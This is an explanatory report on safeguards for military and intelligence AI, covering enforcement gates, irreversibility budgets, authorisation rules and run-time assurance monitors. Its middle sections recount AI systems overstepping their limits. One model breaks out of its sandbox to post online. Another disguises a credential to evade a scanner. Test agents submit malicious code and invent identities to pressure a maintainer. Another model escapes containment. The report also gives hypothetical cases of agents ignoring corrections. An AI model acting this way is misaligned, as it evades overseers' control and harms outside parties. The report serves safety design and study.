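# Execution controls and authorisation regimes for government and defence AI on autonomous platforms and classified data

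## Background on AI in autonomous platforms and classified networks

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) on autonomous platforms and classified networks. An autonomous platform is a drone, vessel, aircraft or weapon whose software steers it and may also find its targets, so an error can kill the wrong people. A classified network is a closed computer system for information that a government keeps secret. Language models now search, summarise and draft documents on these networks, where an error can permanently expose a secret.

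Governments rely on two kinds of safeguard. An execution-level control is a mechanism outside the AI model that permits, holds or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. An authorisation regime is a procedure officials use to decide whether to field a system or connect it to a network. The United States publishes more of its rules on both than other governments do, so most of the public evidence concerns American systems.

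### Autonomous platforms

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones in Operation Spiderweb. When a drone's radio link fails, the pilot loses control and the drone's software determines what it does next. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and rank targets with its onboard cameras, and detonate on impact without a command.

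Russia's V2U reportedly goes further, as it can find, select and attack a target without an operator. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Russia deployed it in February 2025.

US policy draws its main distinction between these two cases, based on who selects the target. The governing document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still track potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. By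 these definitions, the Spiderweb drones appear semi-autonomous and the V2U autonomous.

The definition of "specific target group" is important but leaves some cases open. It includes a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If the swarm's attacks then violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

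Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, about the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms:

- **Human in the loop** corresponds to the semi-autonomous weapon: a person selects the target.
- **Human on the loop** corresponds to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon: the weapon selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
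- **Human out of the loop** corresponds to full autonomy.

The directive counts even a supervised weapon as autonomous, because it needs no further input once someone has switched it on. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit any of these categories. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding when and where to use a weapon rather than manually controlling each shot.

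In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions, not to whole systems, and that anyone who uses the term should specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. This is sound advice, and the directive already follows it in part by allowing a semi-autonomous weapon to track and home in on a target by itself but not to pick the target.

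### Classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purposes broadly as combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details.

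It is not clear how the department will use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In one ordinary use, an intelligence analyst might ask about activity at a foreign port, and the model would search the reports on a secret network and write an answer from them. The risk comes from moving information, because the model may draw on a report that the analyst has no right to see, or the analyst may paste a secret sentence from the answer into a message on an unclassified network.

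The United States has three main classification levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Disclosing information at a higher level could do graver damage to national security. The Pentagon also grades its computing environments by the data they handle. Impact Level 6 handles data up to secret, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term according to Breaking Defense, handles more tightly restricted data. The May agreements cover both levels.

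Under the need-to-know rule, a person with the required clearance may see a particular piece of classified information only if their official duties also require it. Two analysts with the same clearance may therefore have rights to quite different files. A model that can search every file on the network does not apply these restrictions unless someone builds them in.

US law defines a national security system as a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified data. These systems follow different security rules from those for civilian agencies. The term excludes routine business systems such as payroll, but it covers both the computer inside an armed drone and a classified network. Directive 3000.09 treats the two settings differently because it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The officials who review autonomous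 weapons therefore do not review an analyst's language model on a classified network.

### Authority, authorisation and permission

Three ideas run together in ordinary speech, and in many official documents, and need separating.

Only people, not software, hold *authority* in the sense of power given by law and a chain of command, such as a commander's power to order a strike.

*Authorisation* is an official's decision about a system. At the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it approves for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The decision covered the product and the kind of network, and gave users no new power to issue orders.

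*Permission* is what the software can do at a given moment without further human input, which can be much less than the machine is capable of. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission by itself. But the operator must make the final call to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. Just Security attributes this limit to both the system's design and the operating procedure. The difference matters because if a limit exists only in the manual, it restrains the crew, but the software could still fire.

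In practice, approval, authority and permission do not always coincide. A commander with full authority over a strike is not allowed to operate a weapon outside its approval, because the directive requires the heads of US combatant commands to prevent this unless they obtain specific approval. An approved weapon with a willing commander may still lack permission to fire because nobody has given the order. The dangerous case is when permission remains after authority has ended. If a commander calls off an attack while the radio link is down, the drone's software can still carry it out. On a network, a model can keep fetching a project's files for an analyst who has left the project.

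Despite its name, an "authority to operate" is an authorisation, meaning a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The current US policy for both settings is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024. It applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

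The policy rests on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they are to adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance:** they are to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, to test it rigorously, and to see that no company can disable a system on which the military depends.
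- **Accountability:** they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The four adjectives under assurance have definitions of their own, and later policies have to be consistent with them:

- **Controllability** is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and, as needed, to "take corrective action".
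- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
- **Reliability** is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- **Robustness** is the ability of a system to "maintain a level of performance" across "a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions".

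This definition of controllability does not require anyone to stop an action before it takes effect. An agency could satisfy it by watching a system closely and correcting it after a bad result. Steerability concerns the aims that training and instructions give a model, whereas an execution-level control works from outside the model, whatever those aims are. Reliability and robustness differ in the conditions they cover. A drone that always finds its way on a clear test range is reliable there, but it is robust only if it also copes with unexpected fog and jamming.

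The memorandum leaves most of the detail to other documents. It set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September 2026, for a policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a revision of Directive 3000.09. It set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, for standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks.

Readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees a shift in priority from caution to speed, because the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the several layers of review before deployment. The American privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) goes further, calling the commitment to constitutional rights lip service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals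 More Cautious AI Governance* finds real restraints in the memorandum, including protection against models with undetected flaws. The Arms Control Association is right about testing, which the memorandum makes mandatory. The critics have the better case on civil liberties because, as Small Wars Journal observes, the memorandum sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce its commitments.

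### Scale of use

Use of AI across the Pentagon grew quickly during 2026. GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for commercial models, had over 1.3 million users after five months, according to the War Department's announcement of the May agreements. Those users had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By the start of July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By September the department was offering ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers, who may not all use them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In October it launched a pilot programme in which AI will help to manage classification itself (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use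 AI to manage sensitive information*). Errors in classification could spread, because controls on a classified network depend on correct labels.

The largest change for drones is still a plan. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this rank requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without one.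 *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers, so officials will have more weapons to review and operators will have more machines to supervise.

### Controls and approvals

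The table lists the main controls and approvals that apply to US systems in the two settings.

| Control or approval | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement gate | Software, under rules that people set beforehand | As the system attempts an action |
| Run-time monitor | A simple program on the platform | As the platform nears a safety limit |
| Permission to use a weapon | A commander or operator | Before an attack, and during it if the link holds |
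| Limits on what AI can read and disclose | Officials responsible for the data set the rules; software applies them | At each request |
| Contract terms on control of a model | The government and the AI company | Before deployment |
| Authority to operate | The authorising official | Before the system runs on a network |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary for research (development) or acquisition (fielding) | Before formal development and again before fielding |
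| Law-of-war review | Government lawyers, in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel | In preliminary form before formal development, in full before fielding |
| Operational test plans | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for major programmes | Before operational testing |

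## What execution-level control means

Execution-level control descends from the *reference monitor*, a computer security mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read or change a file and allows only those the user is authorised to make. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers that people with different clearances had to share, describes the mechanism and sets three requirements for it: it must run on every attempt, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

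An enforcement gate does the same job for an AI system. On a drone, the AI model proposes an action, such as flying to a position or firing at a target. The gate compares the proposal with rules that people set beforehand and with the system's current permissions, called the permission state. It permits, holds or blocks the action. The command reaches the motors or the weapon only if the gate permits it.

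For the gate to be "always invoked", the model must have no other route to the equipment, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, although the public benchmark it was working on asked for them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted to GitHub.

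"Tamper-proof" means that the model cannot change the gate or its rules. If the rules are stored on a computer where the agent can edit files, the gate is not tamper-proof, however good the rules are.

Of Anderson's requirements, smallness is the hardest to carry over. Engineers can thoroughly test a rule that blocks weapon release outside a set of coordinates. But to enforce a rule against attacking civilians, the gate would have to recognise civilians, which takes a second AI model that nobody can test completely. Designers therefore have to choose between simple conditions that only roughly match what they care about and a gate that falls short of Anderson's standard.

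### How a gate differs from other safeguards

Suppose a drone's AI model proposes to fire at a truck just outside the area where a commander has permitted attacks. Several safeguards might prevent the shot.

The model might refuse because its developers trained it to decline such actions. But the same model both proposes the action and checks it, so whatever causes an error in the proposal can also cause one in the check.

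An operator watching a screen might intervene, but if the operator is distracted, the drone fires. With a gate that requires the operator's approval, the drone does not fire if the operator does nothing.

A written rule of use restrains the crew but not the software. The same is true of an AI company's usage limits, unless software enforces them.

An execution-level gate can block a single shot because the coordinates are wrong and let the drone carry on with the rest of its mission. An off switch stops the whole system once somebody decides to use it, and it does not assess individual actions or undo completed ones.

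### Oktenli's case for a gate

In a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argued for gates of this kind on military systems. In his view, US policy on human judgment "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". His argument has three premises: that actions finish before a human can review them, that harmless steps add up to harm, and that an adversary's prompts can override a model's own restraint.

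This proposal comes from one independent researcher, Oktenli, whose essay reports no tests of it. He may also have a financial interest, since *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, his abstract for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lists four provisional US patents. In the same abstract, he asserts that no fielded system yet adjusts a machine's authority in proportion to trust. But the proposal's premises can be checked against other people's evidence, most of which appeared after his essay.

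### Actions that finish before review

Oktenli argues that if a system acts by default while a human supervises, any action it completes before the human can intervene is in practice taken without authority, and the commander is accountable for a decision he or she never made.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such a case in July 2026. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 runs. Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

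The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when a general alarm flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when a research model found a gap in a network filter and got online from a restricted training environment. The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

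OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that the company has built and connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too. This is an example of a fail-safe default, which is what a system does when permission, data or communication is missing.

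Oktenli imagines an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 200 a minute, it would make about 117 more in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect, and those 35 seconds start only once somebody has noticed the problem and decided to act. A halt system of this kind limits the damage from a runaway agent but cannot stop the first harmful action.

These incidents only partly support the premise. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". An attentive person could have caught the AISI agent during the three days it spent inventing identities. Review came late there mainly because nobody was watching, not because the agent acted too fast. But Oktenli's point holds even without these incidents when an agent completes an attack in seconds, because a person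 who takes ten seconds to react cannot stop an action that takes two.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A control that checks each action in isolation will miss harm that comes from the sequence. One of OpenAI's long-running models tried to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole produces an outcome that nobody would approve. It paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause the run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. This evidence is encouraging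 but limited, because replays do not always reproduce the original behaviour.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a simpler check for military agents, an "irreversibility budget". Every action gets a score s between 0 (easy to undo) and 1 (permanent). After t actions the total is

I(t) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ

and once I(t) reaches a limit B, which the commander sets, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

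The following example, including its scores, is invented to show what the check adds. An AI agent flies a reconnaissance drone and is not allowed to start an attack on any target that a commander has not approved. A loitering munition circles nearby and will dive on anything in its patrol area that a friendly laser marks. The agent proposes five steps.

| Proposed step | Rule that permits it | Score | Running total |
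|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly within sight of a truck | Drones may reposition | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2. Label the truck a suspected rocket launcher on the shared map | Drones may report what they find | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3. Send the truck's position to nearby units | Drones may share positions | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4. Shift the munition's patrol area over the truck | Agents may adjust patrol areas | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5. Point a laser at the truck to measure its distance | Drones may measure distances | 0.8 | 2.0 |

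After step 5 the munition attacks the truck, although no person selected the truck. A gate that checks each step separately permits all five, because a rule allows each one.

If the gate keeps a running total with a limit of 1.5, the result depends on when it counts each step. If it counts only finished steps, the total before step 5 is 1.2, so the laser goes on and the total passes the limit when the truck is already burning. If it adds the proposed step before deciding, the total is 2.0 and it holds step 5 for a person. Sahoo would also make agents submit their planned steps with a projected total, which would expose the problem before step 1, as long as the agent submits its real plan.

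The budget is crude because fifteen harmless changes of position at 0.1 each would also reach 1.5 and interrupt the mission. Sahoo's formula also scores an action without regard to its surroundings, so the laser gets 0.8 whether or not a munition is overhead. A more precise rule would address the combination by forbidding the use of the laser on a vehicle inside a munition's patrol area unless a commander has approved the target. That rule would stop step 5 and allow the fifteen moves, but somebody has to think of it in advance, and the gate needs data on the munition's location.

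Several machines can also divide the steps, so that no single gate receives the whole sequence. Sahoo proposes a second budget for the group. In his scenario, eight drones have budgets of 5.0 each, 40 in total, but the group's budget is 25, so the group has to stop before all the drones can use up their own budgets.

A counter or a list of forbidden combinations meets Anderson's requirement of smallness, so engineers can verify it. A monitor that interprets a whole run may catch combinations that nobody listed, but it is too complex to test completely. It makes sense to use both, and to let the simple check hold an action even when the complex one finds nothing wrong.

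### Restraint that fails inside the model

Oktenli's example of a model's restraint failing is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise.

Nobody needed to deceive the model in the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary the model was using as a record of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

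After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. It attacked anyway, in every sample they observed, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit order therefore helped a great deal, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a control on a weapon. (Such an order would normally stand in the user's instructions or the system's, where a model might give it more weight.)

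A second experiment tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or fewer. Three of those four are newer Anthropic models. They also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

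When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason, such as being unable to open an email or GitHub account. This is the most useful finding for designing gates, because in those runs the obstacles stopped attacks that training had failed to prevent. AISI (2026) drew the same lesson for its own testing, writing in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

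All of this comes from cybersecurity tests with safety filters off, and it gives no failure rate for a model on a drone. For military agents the case is still mostly theoretical. Sahoo describes six ways in which such an agent could drift from its operator's control:

- It interprets an instruction differently from what the operator meant.
- It accepts a correction formally but hardly changes its behaviour.
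- It trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment.
- It takes small steps that together cannot be undone.
- Its actual situation moves away from the operator's picture of it.
- In a group, one compromised agent sets off defensive reactions in the others until the operator loses control of them all.

In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, an enemy feeds surveillance drones false data about a valuable target. The commander orders the drones to ignore it, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The scenario illustrates the failure but doesn't show how likely it is.

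### Three remedies

Oktenli's main remedy is to put the check outside the model, at the point of action, where an adversary's arguments cannot change the result. He would also anchor it in hardware that the AI system does not control. The check treats the model as a black box, which suits armed forces that buy systems they cannot fully inspect. Sahoo would also enforce restrictions outside the part of the system that the agent can influence.

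In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue instead for building the commander's intent into the software, as constraints and weightings that shape every decision. Slow-changing elements such as policy limits would stay fixed, while the weightings would strengthen or dampen the system's quick reactions according to the risk. They share Oktenli's low opinion of last-minute review. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, they write, the AI system may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets in ways that leave little real choice.

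They are right that a gate can only reject bad proposals, not produce better ones. But weightings inside the system are exposed to the same false inputs and manipulation as the rest of it, and their article reports no test results. Their approach would work better as an addition to an outside gate than as a replacement for one.

Oktenli's second remedy is a hold. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. Since August 2026, OpenAI has applied a looser version to its own research, letting work continue after a monitoring alert but requiring teams to pause it if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. Doing nothing is not always safe on a moving platform, because an aircraft without a valid command still needs a course to follow. Run-time monitors deal with that problem, but a system that has lost its permission through jamming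 also needs a safe way to regain it.

The third remedy scales permission to what is at stake. An agent might collect more sensor data or change position by itself, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Each proposal ends in one of four outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort. Sahoo instead scales permission to the current quality of human control, which he scores from 0 to 1 on six measures, taking the lowest. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may do nothing on their own initiative. The two scales could be used together, and a commander would have reason to want both, since a low-stakes action can still go wrong when the operator has lost track of the machine.

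None of Oktenli's three remedies accounts for the cumulative effect of a sequence of steps. He presents each remedy as the answer to one of his premises, but his design needs something like Sahoo's budget to answer the second. In the truck example, permission scaled to the stakes would probably have allowed the first four steps and might have allowed the fifth, because measuring a distance is normally harmless.

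### Objections

A gate can be only as accurate as its input data. If an enemy falsifies a drone's satellite positioning, a gate that permits attacks only inside a certain area will permit one outside it. Oktenli proposes that the system hand over to a human whenever trust in its inputs drops or the proposed action does not match the system's own assessment. This helps against crude interference, which leaves signs such as two sensors that disagree, but not against consistent deception. Sahoo's framework has the same weakness. One of its six measures is the largest gap between the agent's confidence in an assessment and the operator's. If the same false data deceive both, the gap is zero, which the measure treats as perfect agreement. Independent sensors make this kind of deception harder but do not remove the gate's dependence on its inputs.

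Nobody can write rules for every case, so the best approach is to list what is permitted and hold everything else. The AISI agents had no instruction against manipulating people because AISI had not thought one necessary. If AISI had allowed connections only to the sites the task required, and only for downloading tools, the gate would have blocked the fake accounts even though nobody had foreseen them. AISI is now building finer network controls of this kind. But the gate also blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw, and in combat those may include the manoeuvre that would have saved the drone. The list works best where the necessary actions are few and predictable.

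Soldiers are likely to object most strongly that holding actions for approval takes time. Annett and Giordano argue that human approval of every intermediate step gives up the speed that makes AI attractive. A gate does not have to hold every step. The publisher O'Reilly describes a design for business software in which most of an agent's actions run on a fast path inside limits that people have authorised beforehand, and only those that cross a boundary wait for a decision. Checking also uses computing power, even when it delays nothing. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although a simple rule-based gate should need far less.

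Oktenli answers that commanders will not send a system into a fight if they cannot limit what it may do, so control is what lets them use its speed. This argument is persuasive for a planned strike, where a half-minute hold usually does little harm, but much weaker for a ship under missile attack, where a hold that ends in inaction could kill the crew. There the commander has to give permission before the attack begins, and the gate can only enforce the limits of that permission, such as how long it lasts and the directions in which the ship's guns may fire.

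## Run-time monitors that override an autonomous platform

A run-time monitor blocks bad commands, as an enforcement gate does, but it also hands control to a second, simpler controller that steers the platform out of danger. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

The Air Force has had a run-time monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and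 colleagues (2021), opens with this incident because the same design can supervise an AI model.

### How the monitor takes over

The sequence repeats many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which may be an AI model that nobody has fully verified, proposes a command such as a turn or a change of speed.
2. The monitor reads the platform's position, speed and heading, and predicts where the command would take it.
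3. If the platform could still reach safety afterwards, the command passes unchanged.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over and carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or levelling the wings.
5. Once the danger is over, the primary controller gets control back. Some designs return it immediately, and others wait for a set condition.

Step 3 uses the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the platform within its limits indefinitely. This is stricter than checking that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could stop it in time. A boat can stay within its limits by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup might be to circle at a constant height.

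Like an enforcement gate, the monitor treats the AI model as a black box. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup controller, but this work gets no harder as the model becomes more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when the model changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. If a drone's AI kept running into its limits, the drone might never crash, but the backup controller would end up flying the mission.

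### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running system. A complex, high-performance controller runs beside a simple, reliable one. A small decision program switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

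ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the same approach in civil aviation. ASTM approved the first edition in 2017 and the current one, F3269-21, in July 2021 (ASTM, 2021). The standard places an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around a "complex function" that cannot be certified by ordinary means. Its appendices give ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot as worked examples.

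Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which a maker shows before flight that each component is dependable enough for its job. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative for the complex function. A maker can then use car components or software whose source code is unavailable, and can upgrade that software after certification with fewer new approvals. The monitor and recovery function must still meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

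### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is all or nothing. A control barrier function instead lets the monitor trim a command a little at a time as the platform nears a limit. The safe set is every state x for which

h(x) ≥ 0

and a command passes only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

- **x** is the state of the platform: its position, its speed and anything else the monitor tracks.
- **h(x)** is the safety margin, expressed as one number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
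- **dh/dt** is the rate at which the margin would change if the platform carried out the command.
- **α** (alpha) is a positive number that the designer chooses. It sets how quickly the platform may use up its margin.

When h is large, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so the margin is allowed to shrink quickly. As h falls, the margin must shrink more slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it must not shrink at all. If every command satisfies the rule, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never drops below zero. When a command violates the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that complies.

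### A boat approaching a boundary

Suppose that an uncrewed boat must not cross a line at sea. It is heading straight for the line at 20 m/s and can slow down at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 m

The monitor and engine take half a second to respond, during which the boat covers another 10 m. Its navigation system may also be wrong by up to 15 m. A monitor that switches to full braking must therefore act when the boat is 225 m from the line by its own reading, rather than 200 m.

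A barrier function applies the same arithmetic continuously. If d is the distance to the line and v the speed, the margin is

h = d − v²/2 − 25

where the 25 m covers the delay and the navigation error. (Hobbs and colleagues derive the same stopping rule, without the 25 m, for a car approaching a wall.) If the AI model asks for an acceleration u, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u). With v at 20 m/s and α at 0.2 per second, the rule becomes u ≤ h/100 − 1.

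| Distance to the line | Margin h | What the filter allows at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 425 m | 200 m | Speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 325 m | 100 m | Holding speed, but not speeding up |
| 275 m | 50 m | Slowing by at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 225 m | 0 m | Full braking at 1 m/s² |

With α at 1 per second, the boat could hold its speed until it was 245 m from the line, and would then have to go from no braking to full braking almost at once. Raising α gives the AI model more freedom but makes the ride less smooth and leaves less time to notice a problem.

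Suppose that an enemy sends false satellite signals, and the boat's navigation system places it 300 m farther from the line than it is. The switching monitor brakes when the measured distance falls to 225 m, but by then the boat is already 75 m past the line. It travels 10 m more before the brakes take effect and another 200 m while slowing, so it stops 285 m on the wrong side. The software contains no mistake, but the guarantee held only for navigation errors of at most 15 m.

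The designer could allow for an error of 300 m by having the monitor brake 510 m out. That would defeat this deception but not a larger one, and it would also keep the boat out of water it may need.

The guarantee also depends on the boat behaving as the designer's model predicts. If a heavy load limits its deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the boat needs 250 m to stop and would end up 35 m over the line, even with perfect navigation.

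### Auto GCAS in service

Auto GCAS has by far the longest record of saving aircraft among the systems discussed here. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and recovers the aircraft at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and the laboratory's account of a congressional report. It intervenes this late because the U.S. Air Force requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots who fly low on purpose would not tolerate frequent false alarms.

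The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged jet into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. It developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, so all of these figures come from organisations with an interest in its success. But the count of saves is more convincing than the 98% figure, because each save is a specific incident with a surviving pilot.

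The system has been on the F-35 since 2019. Its record comes from flights by human pilots, who spend most of their time well away from the ground and seldom need it. An AI model that learned to fly as low as the system allowed would test it much harder. The system also relies on GPS, so false satellite signals could make it use map data for the wrong location.

### AI-flown tests of the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight software. Pilots on board can take back control. In September 2023, an AI agent flew it in a dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over the programme's 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the U.S. Air Force.

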